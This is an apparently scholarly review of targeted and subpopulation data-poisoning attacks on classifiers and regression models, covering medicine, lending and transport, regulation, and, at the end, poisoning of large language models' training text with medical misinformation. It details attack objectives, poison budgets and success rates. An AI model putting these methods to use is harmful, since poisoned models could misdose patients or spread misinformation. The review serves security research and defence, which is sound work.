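Suppose the one-slope model has a second parameter, $\varphi$, and predicts $y = \theta x + \varphi z$. The feature $z$ is 0 in all 100 clean points, so they don't constrain $\varphi$, and a tiny penalty on large parameters sets it to 0. The clean model predicts 0.2 for an input with $x = 0.2$ and $z = 1$, and the attacker wants to change that prediction. One poison point with $x = 0$, $z = 1$ and $y = -1$ moves $\varphi$ to about −1, and the prediction becomes about −0.8. The slope $\theta$ stays at 1, so the model still fits every clean point. Spoiling all the predictions by bringing $\theta$ to 0 took four poison points, because they had to outweigh the clean points.

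Large networks have many parameters that the clean data barely constrain, so they can often fit a few odd examples without changing their other predictions. The lethal dose conjecture also suggests that such targeted harm is possible, since it implies that predictions about rare cases take the least poison to change.

The simplest attack adds the target to the training data with the wrong label, but anyone who checks the labels could spot it. Researchers have therefore looked for clean-label poison that has the same effect. Three methods from 2018 to 2020, each with a different objective, shaped this work.

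### Feature collision

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, attacked learners who reuse a network that someone else has trained. The reused layers, $f$, turn each image into a list of numbers, and the learner trains only a final layer that separates the classes. The attacker solves

$$\min_x\; \lVert f(x) - f(t) \rVert^2 + \beta\, \lVert x - b \rVert^2$$

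Here $t$ is the target, such as a photo of a fish that the attacker wants the model to call a dog, and $b$ is an ordinary photo of a dog. The first term makes the poison image $x$ resemble the fish in the network's internal representation. The second keeps $x$ looking like the dog to a person, who therefore labels it "dog". Training shifts the boundary between the classes to put the poison image on the dog side, and this moves the fish to that side too.

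In the first test, the learner trained on 1,800 clean photos of dogs and fish plus one poison image. Shafahi and colleagues repeated this with 1,099 different targets, and the attack succeeded every time. Accuracy on the test photos fell by an average of only 0.2 percentage points, from 99.5%. The conditions favoured the attack because the final layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 images to fit. The layer could fit the poison image without getting any clean image wrong, like the model with the extra parameter $\varphi$.

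A single poison image failed when the learner retrained all the layers. The earlier layers changed until the poison image no longer resembled the target inside the network, and the target kept its correct label. Shafahi and colleagues then used 50 poison images made from different photos, each with a faint copy of the target laid over it. On CIFAR-10, these made the network call a chosen bird a dog in about 60% of trials. In a similar test with airplanes, the success rate was 53% for random targets and 70% for those the clean network was least sure about. The learner in these tests started from an already trained network.

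### MetaPoison

Feature collision needs an existing network whose layers stay much the same. In *MetaPoison* (2020), Huang, Geiping and colleagues attacked learners who train from random starting values. They returned to the bilevel problem, with the loss on the target's wrong label as the attacker's objective:

$$\min_{D_p}\; \ell\big(\hat\theta(D_p);\, x_t,\, y_{\text{wrong}}\big)$$

They considered differentiating a whole training run impractical, so they looked only two steps ahead. From a partly trained network with parameters $\theta_0$, the attacker calculates

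$$\theta_1 = \theta_0 - \alpha \nabla L(\theta_0), \qquad \theta_2 = \theta_1 - \alpha \nabla L(\theta_1)$$

where $L$ is the learner's training loss with the poison included. The attacker then changes the poison in the direction that lowers the loss on the wrong label at $\theta_2$. Like back-gradient optimisation, this misses the effect of the steps left out.

Poison computed on one network tended to work only on that network at that stage of training. Huang and colleagues therefore averaged the attacker's gradient over 24 networks at different stages. After each change to the poison, they trained every network for one more pass through the data and restarted any network that had finished training from new random values.

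On CIFAR-10, the attacker altered 500 images, or 1% of the training set, changing their brightness and colour only within small limits. The attack succeeded in 40–90% of trials, depending on the type of network and the pair of classes, and overall accuracy hardly changed. Feature collision never succeeded under the same conditions. Computing the poison took about six hours on one graphics processor. Huang and colleagues also tried the poison on Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service whose network and training settings they could not see. The attack succeeded there more than 15% of the time with 0.5% of the images altered.

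The method can also achieve goals that feature collision cannot. In one test, the attacker altered images of birds so that networks would no longer classify a different bird as a bird, much as someone might submit altered photos of themselves to avoid recognition later. This worked against all 20 networks, but the attacker had to alter 10% of the training set.

### Gradient matching

If the learner trained on the target with the wrong label, the target's gradient would steer the network towards the mistake. In *Witches' Brew* (2020), Geiping, Fowl and colleagues imitated that gradient with correctly labelled images. The attacker makes small changes $\Delta$ to some training images to solve

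$$\min_{\Delta}\; 1 - \frac{g_{\text{target}}^\top\, g_{\text{poison}}}{\lVert g_{\text{target}} \rVert\, \lVert g_{\text{poison}} \rVert}$$

The vector $g_{\text{target}}$ is the gradient that the target would produce with the wrong label, and $g_{\text{poison}}$ is the total gradient of the altered images. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between them, and it equals 1 when they point in the same direction.

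Geiping and colleagues proved that if the learner's training gradient stays aligned with the target's, and the steps are small enough, every ordinary training step also lowers the target's loss on the wrong label. The attacker aligns the gradients using the parameters of only one trained network, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the attack will work on a new one. But in a test with a new network, the average alignment stayed positive throughout training.

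This method needs only one trained network and the images to be altered, which makes it fast enough for ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photos. Computing the poison took less than four hours on one graphics processor, whereas Geiping and colleagues estimated that MetaPoison would need more than 500 days. When they altered 0.05% of the photos, changing each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, the attack on a newly trained ResNet-18 succeeded 80% of the time.

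On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 1% and a looser limit of 16 levels, gradient matching succeeded in 90% of trials against ResNet-18, compared with 42.5% for MetaPoison and 1.25% for the feature-collision objective. These averages come from only ten targets, each tested on eight networks.

The results also depended on whether the attacker anticipated the learner's methods. Learners commonly shift, crop and flip images at random during training, a practice called data augmentation. In one comparison, data augmentation cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 32.5%. When the attacker applied similar random changes while computing the poison, the success rate rose back to 91%.

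### The same attacks under common conditions

Each team had tested its attack differently. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) reran several attacks and changed the conditions one at a time. Feature collision succeeded in 92% of trials in a set-up close to the original, but in 51% when the model was trained with data augmentation and a more common training algorithm. In another test, they kept the poison the same but flipped the target image left to right, and success fell to 7%. A real face or vehicle rarely looks exactly the same twice, so this sensitivity to changes in the image is a serious weakness for an attacker outside the laboratory.

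They then compared the attacks under the same conditions, with random targets, 100 trials per attack and a limit of 8 brightness levels. In every CIFAR-10 test, 1% of the training images were poison. The table gives success rates in per cent and includes two attacks developed from feature collision. Convex polytope surrounds the target with several poison images in the network's feature space, and bullseye polytope puts the target at their centre.

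| Attack | Close to original test | Final layer trained, network known | Final layer trained, network unknown | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92 | 22 | 7 | 1.3 |
| Convex polytope | 88 | 33 | 7 | 0.7 |
| Bullseye polytope | – | 85 | 8.5 | 2.3 |
| Gradient matching | – | – | – | 26 |

Gradient matching was the only one of these attacks that often worked against CIFAR-10 networks trained from scratch, but its 26% success rate was far below the 90% reported in its own paper. This is partly because the benchmark sets a tighter limit on pixel changes, and partly because it averages results over three types of network while the attacker computes the poison on only one. When Geiping and colleagues ran the benchmark, the attack succeeded 45% of the time on the type used to compute the poison and 8% on VGG11, which has a very different design. Computing the poison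 on six networks covering all three types raised the VGG11 figure to 35%. On TinyImageNet, bullseye polytope did better than gradient matching against networks trained from scratch, succeeding in 44% of trials compared with 32%.

### Why some targets are easier than others

An average success rate can hide large differences between targets. In *Not All Samples Are Equal*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) proposed three predictors of which inputs are most at risk. The predictors require only training on clean data, so a defender can use them without running an attack.

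The first is ergodic prediction accuracy, which measures how often the network gets the target right while it is still learning. Over $R$ training runs with $K$ passes through the data in each, it is

$$\text{ergodic accuracy} = \frac{1}{RK} \sum_{r=1}^{R} \sum_{k=1}^{K} c_{rk}$$

Here $c_{rk}$ is 1 if the network in run $r$ classifies the target correctly after pass $k$, and 0 if it doesn't. A target that the network classifies correctly from an early pass onwards has a score near 1 and should be hard to poison.

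The second, poisoning distance, takes the attacker's chosen wrong label into account. It is the size of the smallest single step that makes the clean network give that label:

$$\delta = \min\{\eta > 0 : f(x_t;\, \theta_{\text{clean}} - \eta\, g) = y_{\text{wrong}}\}$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the loss on the wrong label.

The third, written $\tau$, is a minimum budget. It is Lu and colleagues' threshold, the amount of poison needed to cancel the clean data's gradient, calculated for the network that this single step produces. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the average thresholds in Xu and colleagues' main comparison were between 0.04% and 0.34%. The cautious threshold for making the same type of network 21.7 points less accurate overall was about 24%. Both are lower limits, and an actual attack may need more, but the gap shows that changing one prediction can take far less poison than reducing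 overall accuracy.

Xu and colleagues tested the predictors with 72,000 runs of gradient matching on CIFAR-10, at a budget of 1%. For airplanes, the attack succeeded 47% of the time on the 50 targets with the highest ergodic accuracy and 94% on the 50 with the lowest. The poison may not explain all of this gap, because clean networks already misclassify some of the low-scoring targets. A separate test of another attack, bullseye polytope, avoided this problem by using only targets that every clean network classified correctly by the end of training. That attack still succeeded on 50% of the high-scoring targets and 95% of the low-scoring ones.

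Poisoning more of the training data did not close the gap between high-scoring and low-scoring targets. In a test on ten targets of each kind, attacks on high-scoring targets succeeded 64% of the time at a poisoning rate of 1% and 73% at 5%, while attacks on low-scoring targets already succeeded 70% of the time at 0.1%. The clean network's final confidence was a poor substitute for the score for predicting resistance. In one comparison, it averaged above 99.8% both for targets that resisted about half the attacks and for targets that resisted fewer than a tenth.

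The predictors separate the easiest and hardest cases better than they rank ordinary ones. Across 200 randomly chosen airplane images, the correlation between ergodic accuracy and attack success was −0.51 for bullseye polytope but only −0.14 for gradient matching. Poisoning distance and minimum budget each correctly ordered the hardest and easiest wrong labels for eight of the ten classes. On TinyImageNet, ergodic accuracy failed as a predictor, and the lowest-scoring targets were sometimes the hardest to poison. Xu and colleagues suspect that 500 training images per class were too few for the network to learn stably.

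### From one image to a group

Poison computed for one photo may not work on another photo of the same person. To harm a whole group, an attacker must cause errors for members the attacker has never seen. In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) designed attacks for this purpose. On new data, they measured target damage (the rise in error within the group) and collateral damage (the rise in error for everyone else).

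The attacker can only add records and doesn't know the training data, but has a separate sample of the same kind of data. The attacker chooses a target group either by recorded traits, such as race, gender and education, or by running the sample through a surrogate network and sorting it into 100 clusters of records that the network represents similarly. The attacker then adds members of that group with a wrong label. The number added is a multiple of the group's size in the data, so attacking a smaller group takes fewer added records.

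The table shows results when the attacker added about as many records as the group already had. The damage figures are averages over the five worst-hit clusters, so they show what an attacker could do to a well-chosen group, not what would happen to a typical one.

| Task | Accuracy before (%) | Records added (approx.) | Target damage (points) | Collateral damage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in photos (CIFAR-10) | 86.3 | 181 | 61.6 | 1.3 |
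| Gender from faces (UTKFace) | 96.3 | 38 | 38.5 | 2.9 |
| High or low income (Adult) | 83.7 | 45 | 34.3 | 1.4 |
| Opinion of film reviews (IMDB) | 91.3 | 136 | 12.9 | 0.5 |

For the photos, the poisoning rate was about 0.7%. The damage depended heavily on knowing the learner's network. When Jagielski and colleagues used a different type of network to find the clusters, target damage on the photos fell to about 16 points.

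Groups defined by recorded traits were usually harder to attack, but attacks on them bear most directly on fairness. In the income data, accuracy for Black women whose education ended with high school fell from 91.4% to 76.7% when the attacker added twice as many records as the group had. In the face data, accuracy for one age group of Latino and Middle Eastern people fell from 100% to 60%, while accuracy for white people aged 30 to 45 fell by 15 points. The 40-point fall was the same at all three budgets, which suggests that the test set contained very few people from that group. The network received only pixels, with no record of race or age, so leaving such traits out of the data doesn't prevent this kind of attack. At about the same time, two other teams attacked models designed to satisfy fairness rules.

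### Why groups are exposed

Some learners treat each group separately and predict its most common label. An attacker can reverse every prediction for one group, and change nothing else, by adding more wrongly labelled records than the group has correct ones. If a dataset of $n$ records contains $k$ groups, the smallest has at most $n/k$ records, so a dataset with more groups contains some whose predictions take less poison to reverse. Jagielski and colleagues proved that no learner of this type can reliably resist such an attack by computation alone. Trusted, carefully labelled data about the group could still reveal the attack.

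Real networks only partly behave like this. Even when the attacker added twice as many records as a group had, no group's accuracy fell to zero. But larger networks may come closer to treating groups separately, because they have more capacity to memorise rare examples. *Fragile Giants* (Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) ran 1,626 attacks that flipped labels within chosen groups in image and text data, and found that models with more parameters were significantly more vulnerable. It also cites earlier work on linear models for the Adult income data that found no correlation between a group's size and its vulnerability.

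### Does optimisation help against groups?

Most of these group attacks used ordinary records with wrong labels. For the face data, Jagielski and colleagues also tried to improve the poison images by optimising their pixels. One method used the influence formula, and another left out the Hessian, so it needed less computation. The table shows the average target damage, in percentage points, for ten groups when the attacker added about as many images as each group had.

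| What the learner trains | Wrong labels only | Cheaper optimisation | Influence formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer only | 8.4 | 15.5 | 38.6 |
| Whole network | 23.5 | 18.2 | Too slow to finish |

Optimisation more than quadrupled the damage when the learner trained only the final layer, which is a simple model, but weakened the attack when the learner trained the whole network. The formulas assume that the parameters shift only slightly and predictably, which poorly describes a large network during training. This test doesn't rule out better methods, and gradient matching shows that optimised poison can work on large networks.

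Even gradient matching struggles with many targets at once. Jagielski and colleagues used it to make 500 poison images aimed at getting 30 CIFAR-10 images from one class misclassified, and it succeeded on only 7% of the targets. Choosing all 30 targets from one cluster raised this to 13%. Wrong labels are cruder and easier for a person to spot, but they can do more damage to a group.

### How rarity hides a failure

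When a model fails on a rare class, the loss of overall accuracy has a simple upper limit. Let $\beta$ be the class's share of the test data, and let its accuracy fall from $a$ to $a'$. If the other classes do no worse than before, then

$$\text{overall accuracy lost} \;\le\; \beta\,(a - a') \;\le\; \beta$$

In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2025) applied this limit to a network that identifies vehicles from sound recordings made at road junctions in Melbourne. Trucks make up about 3% of the roughly 9,600 clips. If accuracy on trucks falls by 96 points, overall accuracy falls by at most 0.03 × 96, or about 2.9 points. Dahme says the limit holds for any attack method, but it holds only if the attack doesn't reduce accuracy on the other classes.

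In the experiment, the attacker changed the labels of 48 training clips, 0.5% of the dataset, from "truck" to "car". The poisoned networks then classified 95.7% of the test trucks as cars, on average over three training runs. Overall accuracy was 87.6%, the same as without poison. Overall accuracy is not very informative here because cars make up 84.4% of the clips, so a model that classified every vehicle as a car would score almost as well.

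The attacker picked the 48 clips at random and changed only their labels, so the result is evidence that overall accuracy can hide damage to a rare class, not that optimisation makes poison more powerful. The budget is also larger than it sounds, because the attacker relabelled 26% of the roughly 182 truck clips in the training set.

Some of the numbers need checking. Overall accuracy didn't fall at all, though it should have fallen by two or three points if the clean network recognised most trucks. Dahme doesn't report how many it recognised. The largest attack also supposedly relabelled 192 trucks, more than the training set contained. These problems don't affect the limit itself, which follows from simple arithmetic.

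Dahme points out that checking accuracy for each class would expose this attack. The same check would miss an attack on one person and could miss one on a group that the learner's records don't identify.

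## How much harm has been shown in medicine, lending and transport?

Most of the attacks described so far targeted image classifiers whose errors harm nobody directly. Fewer studies use data from medicine, lending and transport, and some of these report the damage in practical terms, such as the effect on a patient's drug dose. In all of them, the researchers attacked models they had trained themselves, rather than systems in use, and measured the resulting errors.

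### Drug doses, loan rates and house prices

In a 2018 study, Jagielski and colleagues poisoned regression models, which predict a number, using three datasets. The first covers 5,700 patients who took warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, and the model predicts each patient's dose from personal details, genes and other medicines. The second contains 887,383 loans made through the US platform Lending Club, and the model predicts the interest rate. The third contains the sale prices of 1,460 houses.

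To treat the datasets equally, they took 1,400 records from each and used a third of these, about 467 genuine records, for training. They then added between 19 and 117 false records, giving poisoning rates of 4% to 20%. They tested four kinds of linear regression: ordinary least squares, ridge regression, LASSO (which penalises the absolute sizes of the parameters) and elastic net, a mixture of ridge and LASSO.

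Jagielski and colleagues used the hypergradient loop. Their baseline was an existing attack on classifiers, which they adapted to regression. Each poison point began as a copy of a genuine record, with its response $y$ (the dose, rate or price, rescaled to between 0 and 1) replaced by $1-y$. The attacker then adjusted only the features to raise the error on the genuine training data.

They varied each of these choices. The response could start at 0 or 1, whichever was further from the true value. The attacker could adjust the response along with the features, or aim to raise the error on separate validation data. The table shows the resulting mean squared error for LASSO at a poisoning rate of 20%.

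| Starting response | Attacker adjusts | Attacker's objective | House prices | Loan rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1-y$ | Features | Training error | 0.054 | 0.027 |
| 0 or 1 | Features | Training error | 0.172 | 0.033 |
| $1-y$ | Features and response | Training error | 0.052 | 0.029 |
| 0 or 1 | Features and response | Training error | 0.172 | 0.032 |
| $1-y$ | Features and response | Validation error | 0.369 | – |
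| 0 or 1 | Features and response | Validation error | – | 0.038 |

On the house price data, starting the attack from an extreme response tripled the error. Adjusting the response made almost no difference while the attacker's objective was the training error, but then switching to the validation error multiplied the damage by seven. At a poisoning rate of 12%, the mean squared error was already 0.369, which corresponds to a typical miss of 61% of the whole price range. The poisoned model was therefore less accurate than always predicting the middle of the range, which would never miss by more than 50%.

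The loan model was harder to damage. The best optimised attack produced only 1.4 times the error of the baseline attack, and the model's predictions were typically off by about 19% of the range of interest rates. Jagielski and colleagues note that a straight-line model fits the loan data poorly even before an attack. An attacker can place false records further from the genuine ones when the genuine ones lie close to the line, which may explain why the house-price model was damaged more.

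An attack without optimisation sometimes did as much damage as an optimised one. Jagielski and colleagues also tested a statistical attack, which draws random records with the same averages and correlations as the real data, pushes every feature to 0 or 1, and sets the response to the extreme that raises the loss most. This took a tenth of a second or less, while the optimised attack took minutes. On the loan data with LASSO, the statistical attack did 11% more damage than the best optimised attack. With ridge regression, the two did similar damage on both the warfarin and loan data.

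### What happened to the warfarin doses

For warfarin, Jagielski and colleagues also calculated how far the optimised attack moved each patient's predicted dose. The table gives their results at a poisoning rate of 20%.

| Share of patients | Dose changed by at least (ridge) | Dose changed by at least (LASSO) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 32% | 37% |
| 75% | 88% | 93% |
| 50% | 151% | 139% |
| 25% | 274% | 224% |
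| 10% | 460% | 359% |

With LASSO, the predicted dose changed by at least 139% for half of the patients and by at least 359% for a tenth. At a poisoning rate of 8%, the median change was 75%. These figures are quantiles, although the study's summary describes some of them as averages.

A dose can't fall by more than 100%, so any larger change is an increase unless the model predicted a negative dose. The median dose before the attack was 30 mg a week. Raising that by 139% gives about 72 mg.

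Too much warfarin causes bleeding, and too little lets clots form. But doctors don't rely on a predicted dose alone. They adjust the dose until the patient's INR, a measure of how long blood takes to clot, is in the target range (2 to 3 for most patients). A pharmacist would probably question a dose several times the usual size, and blood tests should reveal many of the remaining errors, although a patient could come to harm before the first test. A hospital that tried the model on a few trusted records would also notice that most of its predictions were badly wrong. Ordinary checks are therefore most likely to catch the largest changes in the table. Jagielski and colleagues did not simulate any of these checks.

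### Are these poisoning rates small?

Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020) report in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* that the warfarin data came from 59 contributors, who supplied an average of 1.7% each. A poisoning rate of 8% therefore equals the data from about five average contributors, and 20% equals the data from about twelve, so neither rate is small for an attacker working alone.

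Müller and colleagues tested a poisoning rate of about 2%, which one contributor could reach. Their attack takes a substitute dataset, picks the patients whose doses are closest to the lowest or highest allowed value, and moves each dose to the opposite extreme. It leaves each patient's other details unchanged and doesn't solve a bilevel problem.

Müller and colleagues tried this attack on seven kinds of model. It raised the median model's average error from about 8.5 mg a week to about 11.1 mg. They call a predicted dose acceptable if it is within 20% of the patient's true dose. The number of patients with an acceptable dose fell by 21% for the median model and by 11% for a neural network. Huber regression, which gives less weight to large errors than least squares does, was almost unaffected.

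This is better evidence of a realistic threat than the results at 20%. An average error of 11 mg a week is much harder to notice than a doubled dose, and a hospital might attribute it to the difficulty of predicting doses. Doctors would still use blood tests to adjust the dose, but more patients would start on the wrong one. The experiment provides little evidence about optimisation, however, because the attack only swapped extreme values. An optimised attack at the same rate might do more damage.

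Müller and colleagues also found that Jagielski and colleagues' statistical attack hardly affected flexible models. At a poisoning rate of 10%, it raised a neural network's mean squared error only from 0.051 to 0.055. The attack places false records at extreme combinations of features, where genuine records are rare, so a neural network can fit both kinds of record, while a linear model has to compromise between them. The swapped doses are harder to fit because they contradict the records of genuine patients with similar features. Across 26 datasets, a poisoning rate of about 4% doubled the mean squared error of most of the models tested.

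### Other medical models

Before the warfarin tests, *Systematic Poisoning Attacks on and Defenses for Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Mozaffari Kermani, Sur-Kolay and colleagues, 2015) presented a procedure for poisoning medical data that doesn't depend on the type of model. The paper showed that it worked with six learning algorithms and five health datasets. An attacker could use it to cause errors in general or to make the model favour a particular diagnosis. Summary statistics of the training data were enough to carry out the attack, and it sometimes worked with no access to the data, though less effectively.

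The damage from cruder poisoning depends heavily on the type of model. *Adversarial Attacks to Machine Learning-Based Smart Healthcare Systems* (2020) describes test attacks on models that monitor patients' vital signs. The attacks altered the recorded status of some patients in the training data. Altering 30% of the records lowered the accuracy of logistic regression by 28%, but lowered the accuracy of a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, by only 2%. Altering 10% of the records lowered the accuracy of a neural network by 10%.

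Logistic regression therefore lost roughly one percentage point for each percentage point of altered records. Costa and colleagues' optimised attack on a breast cancer model, also a logistic regression, did no more damage relative to the share of data it poisoned. The two datasets are too different for a fair comparison of the attacks, but the cancer result shows that an optimised attack doesn't always severely damage a medical model.

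### Lending and finance

The loan data used by Jagielski and colleagues remain a common test. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* extends the work on these loans to neural networks and also covers heart disease and the energy use of household appliances. It is, by its own account, the first analysis of optimal poisoning against neural networks that predict numbers.

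These experiments assume that the attacker can invent complete loan records, including the interest rate. An ordinary borrower can't do this, because borrowers supply some of the features, such as their income, but the platform sets the rate. A borrower can default on a real loan, but that costs money and creates only one record. To choose both the features and the response freely, an attacker would usually need access to the lender's records or to a company that supplies them.

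The number of false records needed is also a serious obstacle to an attacker. In the experiments, 41 false loans gave a poisoning rate of 8%, but reaching the same rate in the full Lending Club dataset would require about 77,000.

*When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of trustworthy AI in finance, describes how someone could flip the labels that record whether particular borrowers defaulted, so that a credit model approves risky loans or rejects good applicants. It gives no example of a lender that suffered this attack. The survey also covers a 2022 experiment on neural networks that forecast stock prices and futures returns, in which the attacker chose which labels to flip according to the profit at stake. Flipping 10% of them raised losses by more than 130%. Market prices are public and many firms keep copies, so an outsider would struggle to change a tenth of them unnoticed, although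 the survey calls 10% a very small budget.

### Transport models with physical limits

Transport models often include rules about what is physically possible. For example, a model of queues at a junction may include the shortest and longest time a traffic light can stay green. *Model-Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks against ITS Applications with Provable Convergence* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that such constraints can stop the usual hypergradient from working, because the trained parameters may no longer change smoothly with the data.

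They illustrate this with a learner that picks the smallest number $\hat y$ that is at least $x$ and at least $-x$. The solution is $\hat y = |x|$. The attacker controls $x$, starts at 0 and wants to maximise

$$G(x) = x + 2\hat y = x + 2|x|$$

This function has a kink at 0, so it has no gradient there. $G$ rises by 3 per unit when $x$ moves right and by 1 per unit when $x$ moves left. Wang and colleagues calculate a separate slope, called a semi-derivative, for each direction and then move the data in the best direction.

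They tested the method on a support vector machine that predicts whether a vehicle will change lanes. The model uses the vehicle's sideways speed and its distance from the vehicle in front, both taken from recordings of traffic on the US-101 motorway. Each altered record had to stay close to its original values and within realistic limits for speed and distance.

The model trained on clean data gave sideways speed a weight of −7.64 and distance a weight of −13.34. The attacker wanted to make the two weights equal and did so by slightly changing four records, which shifted the model's decision boundary significantly. An ordinary gradient attack progressed more slowly and stopped early.

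The result shows that an attack can stay within physical limits and still change a model in the way the attacker wants. But making two weights equal is only an indirect measure of danger, because it doesn't show how many lane changes the model would miss. The truck recordings from Melbourne are better evidence of errors on the road, although the records for that attack were chosen at random. Wang and colleagues also assumed that the attacker knows the model and all the training data, and can alter any vehicle's record. They cite crowdsourced data, such as the journeys that phone users share with Google Maps, as a reason for concern, but a user who shares false journeys can't edit other people's.

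Their proof that the attack always reaches an attainable target assumes that the attacker's objective is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards everywhere as the data change. The one-slope model can violate this assumption. Suppose a poison point must have $y = 1$ and the target slope is 0.6. The attacker can reach the target by putting the point at $x = -1$. But if the point starts at $x = 0.8$, small steps towards the target slope lead to $x = 1$, where the slope is 1 and the attack stops.

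### Who could alter the data?

In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) consider insiders the main threat. They list radiology technicians, pathology staff, data analysts and research coordinators among the people who can add or change records as part of their jobs. When several hospitals train a model together, one compromised hospital could affect all of them. A poisoned model from an outside supplier could affect many more hospitals.

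The optimised attacks require more than an insider's access provides. Abtahi and colleagues assume an attacker who knows roughly what type of model the hospital uses but has no access to its code or training system. This attacker might not know which records the learner will discard, how it will prepare the rest or when it will retrain the model, and the hypergradient depends on these details.

False records also have to look possible. The warfarin data have 67 features, many of them categorical, such as gene variants. Splitting the categorical features into columns of zeros and ones produces 167 features. The statistical attack of Jagielski and colleagues sets each column separately, so a false patient could have two incompatible variants of the same gene. A simple check would reject that record. The attack by Guedes-Ayala and colleagues on house price and health data shows that valid records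 can still do harm, because it gives every false record exactly one value for each categorical feature.

### Does poison work without the real data?

Jagielski and colleagues compared the damage from poison computed on a substitute dataset with that from poison computed on the real training data. The table shows the ratio of the resulting errors, so a value above 1 means the poison from substitute data did more harm.

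| Data | Optimised, LASSO | Optimised, ridge | Statistical, LASSO | Statistical, ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warfarin | 1.09 | 1.30 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Loans | 1.03 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 0.99 |
| Houses | 1.78 | 0.48 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

Optimised poison built from substitute data did at least as much damage as poison built from the real data in five of the six cases, and about half as much in the sixth. It is odd that knowing less should help, because an attacker with the real data could have used the same poison. Either the search on the real data did not find the best attack, or the differences are partly chance, since each figure is an average of only five runs.

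This test favoured the attacker, who still knew the features and the learning algorithm. Müller and colleagues assumed that the attacker did not know the type of model, but the substitute data were a random quarter of the dataset the learner used. A real attacker might have data on patients from a different country or loans from a different year.

*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* splits its data at random, so the training and test records come from the same period. The paper explains that a split by date would make it hard to separate the effect of the poison from natural changes in the data over time. Real lenders train on past loans and use the model on future ones, so they would face the same difficulty when trying to work out why a model had become less accurate.

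### Evidence from systems in use

Abtahi and colleagues drew on 41 security studies and concluded that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise health care AI, typically with success rates of 60% or more. These rates measure how often a backdoored model misbehaves when its input contains a trigger. Most come from laboratory tests on general image or text datasets, although some tests used medical images.

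They also argue that the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share of the training data. That may be true of a backdoor, because clean data give the model little evidence about how to respond to the trigger. But it doesn't follow for attacks on general accuracy, where poison has to outweigh the genuine records. With 10,000 clean points instead of 100, the attacker in the one-slope model would need 400 poison points instead of four to bring the slope to zero.

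To apply the research to hospitals, Abtahi and colleagues constructed eight scenarios, such as a pneumonia detector that fails for certain groups of patients and a transplant system that favours certain hospitals. They state that these are not documented incidents. They rated their confidence in five scenarios as medium and in three as low. None received a high rating, which required direct support from studies relevant to health care. Their estimates of how long an attack would go unnoticed, often 6 to 12 months, are expert judgements.

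None of these studies of medicine, lending and transport describes a real incident involving optimised poison. Müller and colleagues write that poisoning "has already been observed in real-life scenarios", but the two works they cite are a laboratory test of feature collision by Shafahi and colleagues and a study of attacks on malware detectors. People did corrupt Microsoft's chatbot Tay with offensive messages, but they did not need to optimise those messages.

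The absence of known incidents is weak evidence that none has occurred. A poisoned medical model could look like one that is biased or out of date, and a hospital might retrain it without finding the cause. Attackers may also have easier options, since someone who can alter thousands of training records may be able to change a patient's prescription or a loan decision directly.

### What the law requires

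Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, their security must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attempts to manipulate the training data. The Article also covers attacks on pre-trained components, which matters for hospitals that buy a model and adapt it. It doesn't specify a poisoning rate that systems must withstand or a particular test.

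These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, which include safety components of road traffic management and assessing people's creditworthiness. It postponed them to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Medical devices were in that category when the EU passed the Act.

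In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices that use AI. Abtahi and colleagues say it expects manufacturers to monitor a device's performance throughout its life and to plan in advance how they will update the model. They argue that this approach mainly addresses gradual loss of accuracy, and that the FDA and its European counterparts should require tests of resistance to poisoning before a device goes on sale. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, however, the FDA lists data poisoning among the cybersecurity risks that manufacturers should consider.

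Privacy law can make an attack harder to investigate. To find a group of false patients, a hospital may have to compare the records of many real ones. Abtahi and colleagues report that most institutions avoid such checks on identifiable records because they fear breaking the rules. Both the main US health privacy law and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation allow hospitals to process data for legitimate operational or security purposes. But a hospital has to set up a formal monitoring procedure, document its reasons, and avoid discriminating against the patients whose records it flags.

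## Does optimisation matter for poisoning large language models?

Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, learn mostly from text on the public web. Anyone can add to that text, whereas few outsiders can add records to a hospital's or a lender's training data. Several studies have shown that a tiny amount of poisoned text can plant a behaviour in a large language model, but most of them used unoptimised text, so they are weak evidence about optimised poison.

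Developers train these models in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it, across billions or trillions of tokens. Developers then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of examples, for instance to make it follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

### Plain text can plant a behaviour

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, put AI-generated medical misinformation into The Pile, a widely used training dataset. They replaced 1 million of 100 billion tokens (0.001%) with 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation. Harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8%, according to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. TechSpot reports that more than 7% of the answers contained incorrect information at this level of poisoning, but the 4.8% rise is a better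 measure of the poison's effect because clean models also make mistakes. Standard medical benchmarks did not reveal which models were poisoned, according to NYU Langone, the team's medical centre.

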